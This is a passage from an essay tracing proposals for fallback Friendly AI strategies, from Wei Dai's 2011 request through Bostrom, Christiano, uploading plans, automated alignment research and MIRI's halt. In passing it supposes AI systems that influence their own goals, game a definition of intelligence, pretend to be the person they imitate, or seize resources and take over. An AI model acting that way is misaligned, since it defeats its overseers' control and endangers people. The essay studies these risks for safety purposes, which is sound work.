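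A reader who wanted to defend actively against unfriendly AI proposed the name "SIAI Emergency Optimization Suppression Unit", using the Singularity Institute's initials. One person replied that it sounded like a terrorist cell, and another said that any organisation with that name would become a superintelligence's first target.

The commenter who wanted a singleton also suggested designing the AI to reflect as deeply as possible on where its utility function came from, releasing it at the last possible moment, and praying that this reflection led it to good values.

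### Was it a mistake to ask for backup plans?

One commenter answered the whole thread with a sarcastic list of eight plans. They included an international conspiracy to stop people from using computers, an AI that asks a simulated human for permission until its questions drive that human insane, and a brain emulation that modifies itself without understanding what it is doing. The list also included orgasmium, the question-answering AI, the AI that settles arguments and Wei Dai's simulated Earths. The commenter apologised for the sarcasm but considered the suggestions useless at best, and more probably excuses to stop thinking that would sacrifice everything people care about. The commenter wanted to return to the old game of knocking down proposals to show how hard FAI is.

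Finding a flaw wins that game, but it justifies rejecting a backup plan only if the plan could fail in ways worse than extinction, such as by creating huge numbers of suffering minds.

The commenter who was convinced that Yudkowsky knew there was no backup plan added, "The only way to solve this problem is to solve this problem." That may be true, but it doesn't suggest what to do if the solution comes too late.

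One objection was that people would probably learn how easy seed AI is only once one was running. This counts most against uploading, near-human assistance and taking power, because all three need time between the warning and the first FOOM.

None of the proposals clearly passes all three of Wei Dai's tests.

| Plan | Simple to specify? | Ready in time? | Makes a positive Singularity more likely? |
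|---|---|---|---|
| AI that only answers formal questions | Yes, compared with CEV | Probably | Barely, because rivals can still build a UFAI |
| Uploading with the help of such an AI | Partly, since every research problem needs a formal statement | Doubtful | Yes, if the uploads stay trustworthy and are capable enough |
| One AI for each person | No, unless a single person's wishes are easy to define | Doubtful | Only if deterrence works |
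| AI with one simple value | Easier than CEV | Possibly | Only if that value is most of what matters |
| Near-human AI that helps with CEV | Partly, since its limits must hold | Possibly | Yes, if people can check its work before a rival succeeds |
| Narrow AI that helps to create a singleton | It avoids the need for a seed AI's utility function at first | Doubtful | It could buy time, but much depends on who takes power |

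## How have later strategies answered the same question?

Others kept returning to Wei Dai's question after 2011, but little in their work suggests that his September post was the reason. Its influence is most likely to appear in a series on AI strategy that Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, wrote for LessWrong in 2012 and 2013. The series opens with a question from an earlier 2011 post, in which Wei Dai argued for uploads or intelligence amplification (IA) first. He asked which way to nudge the future to make a good outcome most likely. Muehlhauser listed that earlier post as background when he wrote about IA in 2013, but he did not list the request for backup plans.

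In 2019 Wei Dai wrote his own list of AI safety "success stories", crediting the idea to another researcher's use of the phrase. The later plans probably resemble the 2011 ones because their authors faced the same shortage of time.

### Could an AI borrow its values from elsewhere?

Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) is the closest match to the 2011 request. He thought coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was far beyond anyone's ability to code and wanted a simpler goal to fall back on "in case we cannot figure out in time how to implement CEV". His proposal, named after a desperate long pass in American football, was to give our AI a reason to follow other superintelligences that may exist elsewhere in the universe, in the hope that some of them have values close to ours.

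Having the AI copy whatever alien AIs build would require a definition of similarity. A large person is more like a small person than like a cylinder of the large person's size and mass, but a crude physical measure could rank the cylinder as closer. Bostrom therefore suggested a goal that other AIs could satisfy with few resources. Our AI's goal would be for a "cookie", perhaps a particular one-megabyte file, to exist in every Hubble volume, the region of space observable from one place. It cannot make distant cookies itself, so it would offer alien AIs some influence over its behaviour in return for making them. Because the two sides could never exchange messages, each would have to predict what the other would do and keep its half of the bargain, an arrangement called acausal trade.

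The programmers could add this goal to whatever main goal they managed to write. When the main score U₁ is not negative, the combined utility function is:

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂

U₂ is the score for cookies, which ranges from 0 to 1, γ sets how much cookies matter, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the AI interested in cookies even when U₁ is zero. Suppose the main goal goes wrong, so that U₁ counts only paperclips, and the AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies. With γ at 0.1, raising U₂ from 0 to 0.01 multiplies the paperclip score by 1.001, so the AI should give up about 10⁸ galaxies for that increase. If alien AIs capture 1% of those galaxies, 1% of these AIs have human-friendly values, and those values get 1% of the weight within that group, humans get about 100 galaxies. Bostrom gives 1,000, ten times what his formula yields, but either would be far better than extinction.

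If U₂ is defined as the fraction of Hubble volumes with a cookie, and only one volume in 10²⁰⁰ contains a superintelligence, no trade could raise U₂ by more than 10⁻²⁰⁰, so our AI would ignore the possibility of trade. Counting alien AIs instead of volumes avoids this, but then the programmers have to define "independently created superintelligence". The file is the only part of the plan that is easy to specify. Nobody knows whether such AIs exist, whether they would trade, or whether the ones that did would be kind.

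### Could it work out what people would decide?

Indirect normativity means defining an AI's goal through a process that would find the right goal, as CEV does, instead of writing the goal down. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the computer scientist Paul Christiano tried to make such a process precise enough to state as mathematics.

The programmers record a large amount of what one person's brain takes in and does. They define the person's mind as the simple program that best explains the recordings. They then describe an imaginary environment in which this mind has unlimited time and an immensely powerful computer. The mind could study philosophy, run copies of itself or found a research institute. When it has finished, it defines a single number, and the real AI tries to make that number as high as possible.

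Nobody has to run the deliberation, because the AI only has to reason about what it would probably produce. A spectator can similarly be confident that a grandmaster would beat a beginner without seeing the game. An AI with weak hardware could start from rough guesses, such as that the person would not want everyone killed, and refine them as it improved. Unlike Wei Dai's simulated Earths, this plan does not need vast computing power at the start or a team to judge the results.

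One critic called it superficial to hand the problem to non-existent people on non-existent hardware, and compared it to building a city on the Moon to solve global warming. The critic could see a reason to consider such a scheme only if a team had very little time but enormous computing power, which is close to the case Wei Dai had asked about.

Other readers worried that the AI might decide it could not predict the deliberation well enough and consume the universe to carry it out. They also worried that it might influence the answer. If the imaginary researchers tried to predict the AI, its policies could affect what they wrote, and it would prefer a goal that is easy to satisfy. The reply was that the deliberation should take no input from the AI, and should not run a copy of it, until the people inside understand how to do so safely. That depends heavily on their judgement, and nobody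 knew how to show that a reasonably intelligent person would be intelligent enough.

Christiano believed the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution. In *Indirect decision theory*, he later questioned how much theory people must settle for themselves, and was not convinced that they had to settle decision theory rather than leave it to an AI.

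When a LessWrong user brought up Christiano's work in 2012, Wei Dai saw it as a possible way to build a Friendly AI directly. He also thought the risk of an outcome worse than extinction was higher for designs that are close to uploading or that extract values from people automatically than for designs with hand-coded values. An AI that is almost right about human values may keep people alive in conditions they would hate, while one built only to make paperclips would have no reason to keep them alive.

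### What if the AI were a copy of somebody?

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 LessWrong post, takes the link with uploading further. It starts by observing that if somebody scanned your brain and ran a faster copy, the copy would probably want much the same things as you. Its author has never seen a convincing alignment plan except mind uploading. Since nobody can scan a brain in enough detail, the author proposes training a program to imitate one person's decisions until it amounts to an upload.

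Predicting a person can be harder than being one. A program that predicts someone has to give the probability of every decision they might make, while a program that imitates them needs to produce only one plausible decision. Training for prediction could therefore produce a program that is smarter than the person and only pretends to be them. The author proposes to make prediction easier by supplying recordings of the person's brain activity. If the recordings are too recent, the program can read off a decision the person has already made, so the training gradually switches to older ones. The author would also start from an untrained network, because a large existing model might already be too capable.

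The post shows two weaknesses in this approach. The recordings must capture everything outside the person that affects the decisions, or the program will also have to learn to predict the rest of the world. The author calls this the biggest obstacle. The resulting mind would also use computing power much less efficiently than ordinary AI. It might speed up alignment research a hundredfold, but only while somebody holds back the more dangerous systems.

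In his replies, Wei Dai doubted that the imitation would stay accurate in situations unlike its training, and he objected that the plan depended on a disputed theory of what values are. He was most afraid that people with the resources of whole stars would do terrible things. The author suggested choosing the first uploads for their philosophical competence. Wei Dai answered that many people would oppose this because the candidates would be unrepresentative. He thought, for example, that philosophically competent people were more likely to be atheists.

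Wei Dai preferred to pause AI for several decades, probably enhance human intelligence, and learn how philosophical problems get solved before building an AI that is good at solving them. He thought uploading a few carefully chosen people might also be acceptable, "albeit a lot scarier". Uploading was one of the two routes he had recommended in 2011.

### Can limited AI buy enough time?

Wei Dai's 2019 list has five success stories. In the first, a friendly AI takes over and acts on human values. In another, people use a limited AI for one decisive act, such as preventing anyone from building a dangerous rival, and then it stops. In a third, AIs follow their users' current wishes and can compete with AIs that do not. In the remaining two, AI only assists people. In one of these, governments restrict advanced AI but allow safer systems that cure diseases in the meantime. In the other, a leading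 project uses AI research assistants to extend its lead and finish the safety work.

The list is broader than the 2011 request because most of these AIs do not need a goal that is safe to maximise forever. But each strategy depends on something outside the AI. Restrictions require governments to cooperate, and a research assistant helps only if its owners have a lead and use it for safety work.

Wei Dai had argued about the assistant idea in the comments on Muehlhauser's series. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought FAI was unlikely to be ready in time and wanted the first general AIs to be oracles, which only answer questions. Wei Dai replied that an oracle is a short step from an unfriendly AI but a long way from an FAI. Armstrong expected a period in which people could see that superintelligence was possible, take safety seriously and run experiments.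 Wei Dai asked how long that period would last once the knowledge began to spread.

AI companies have since made a version of Armstrong's bet. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team whose first goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, but it disbanded the team the next year. In October 2025 the company set new targets of building an AI that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith argues that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour to make civilisation better at handling the alignment problem, including by automating alignment research.

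The same labour also speeds up work on more powerful AI. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is four years away and a solution to alignment is twelve, so the world would need an eight-year pause. If AI makes both kinds of research four times faster, they will take one year and three, and the pause needed falls to two years. If alignment research only doubles in speed, because people find it harder to check, the pause has to last five years. On these numbers, automation shortens the pause but doesn't make it unnecessary.

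### Why did the Institute turn to a halt?

In 2012 the Singularity Institute still hoped that FAI researchers could win the race. Muehlhauser said Yudkowsky seemed set on a small private team, while he was not committed to that approach or even to building FAI. Wei Dai wanted an organisation that was not committed to any particular plan and would act once the evidence was clearer. He also feared that open research would help careless builders, and admitted that even he was having trouble stopping his own work on decision theory.

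The organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then spent years working openly on basic theory. According to Open Philanthropy's 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky's next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, organised the work around reliable agents, agents that tolerate their designers' errors, and the specification of values. One of its topics was how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself, which any seed AI would have to do.

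In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an international shutdown of large AI training runs. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, an essay by MIRI's Nate Soares, explains much of the pessimism. Developers can produce more powerful systems without learning how they work, and a science that explained them would probably increase their power long before it solved alignment. Wei Dai had the same worry when he hesitated over decision theory.

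MIRI's demand for a halt is much closer to Wei Dai's position from earlier in 2011 than to MIRI's own position at the time. Wei Dai had wanted to delay all significant AI work while smarter people grew up. In 2013, Muehlhauser disputed the need for intelligence enhancement, because he thought people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if nobody was racing them to unfriendly AI. One reader replied that the important question was how often such a team would wrongly believe it had succeeded, and expected a team with IQs above 200 to make that mistake less often.

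Another reader proposed giving the AI itself the goal of making a chosen group of people smarter, all at about the same rate, with a penalty whenever it was smarter than they were. It would give little weight to the distant future, which those people would decide. This is a backup plan in Wei Dai's sense because it tries to put somebody better in charge instead of specifying human values. But the AI would need to start out smarter than people to help them, as the reader admitted. The programmers would also have to define intelligence in a way the AI could not game.

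A halt also falls outside the September post's question, which assumed that nobody could stop the other builders or delay them for long enough. A halt is feasible only if that assumption is false, and it may become less feasible over time. The 2025 uploading plan describes a long pause as welcome but unlikely, because a pause gets harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper. If better chips and methods halved the hardware needed for a dangerous training run every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years.

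### How much delay is politically possible?

More recent plans start from how much cooperation is available. In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, set out Plans A to D for misalignment risk. Plan A assumes a strong international agreement and years of slower progress, while Plan B assumes a government that helps its own companies gain time. Under Plan C, the leading company acts alone and uses its lead to work on safety. Plan D is for a company that mostly does not take the danger seriously, where a small group of employees does what it can with a little of the computing power. Plan D is closest to Wei Dai's case because it does not depend on anyone slowing down.

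*Paths and waystations in AI safety*, from Carlsmith's series, treats a pause, automated researchers and enhanced people as stages that can support each other, and includes brain emulation among the possible sources of labour. It also favours small improvements in how well civilisation copes over a search for absolute safety, which fits the reasoning that a backup plan can be worthwhile even if it only improves the odds.

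The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its Plan A in 2026. *Introducing Plan A* says that "nobody has a plan" for the possibility that AI turns out to be real, and that people who want to regulate AI or react to events first need to know what they are aiming for. One reader called the plan fantasy because it assumes that the United States makes only good decisions. Another asked how the plan would change if self-improvement stalled, whereas Wei Dai had asked what to do if seed AI turned out to be easy.

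Without an agreement, a company that postpones its next model gives its own safety staff more time, but gives the world very little extra time if its rivals are close behind.

### Has seed AI turned out to be easy?

The order Wei Dai feared has mostly come about, with capable AI arriving well before human brain emulation. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of the information about each cell's behavior that an emulation would need. Human enhancement has not produced a generation of people as capable as von Neumann, and nobody has a finished theory of FAI.

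People in the 2011 debate imagined an "easy" seed AI as one small enough for a few people to write by hand. Today's systems are huge neural networks that companies train on large datasets in expensive data centres. The hardware makes dangerous projects easier for governments to find and slow down. But training leaves no obvious place to insert a utility function, so even with a perfect answer to the 2011 request, a developer would still have to find a way to build it into a trained model.

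AI can also do a large share of AI research without setting off a FOOM. If it takes over a quarter of a company's research, and that part no longer needs any human time, the company can do only about a third more research, because people still do the other three quarters. If the share reaches 90%, the company can do ten times as much. Even then, progress may continue at its old rate if each further advance is harder to make.

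Someone may still build a small seed AI. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that future AI will differ from present systems and, unless there is a conceptual breakthrough, will pursue its goals without caring whether people live or die. If such an AI also needed far less hardware, no one could use the data centres to stop it.
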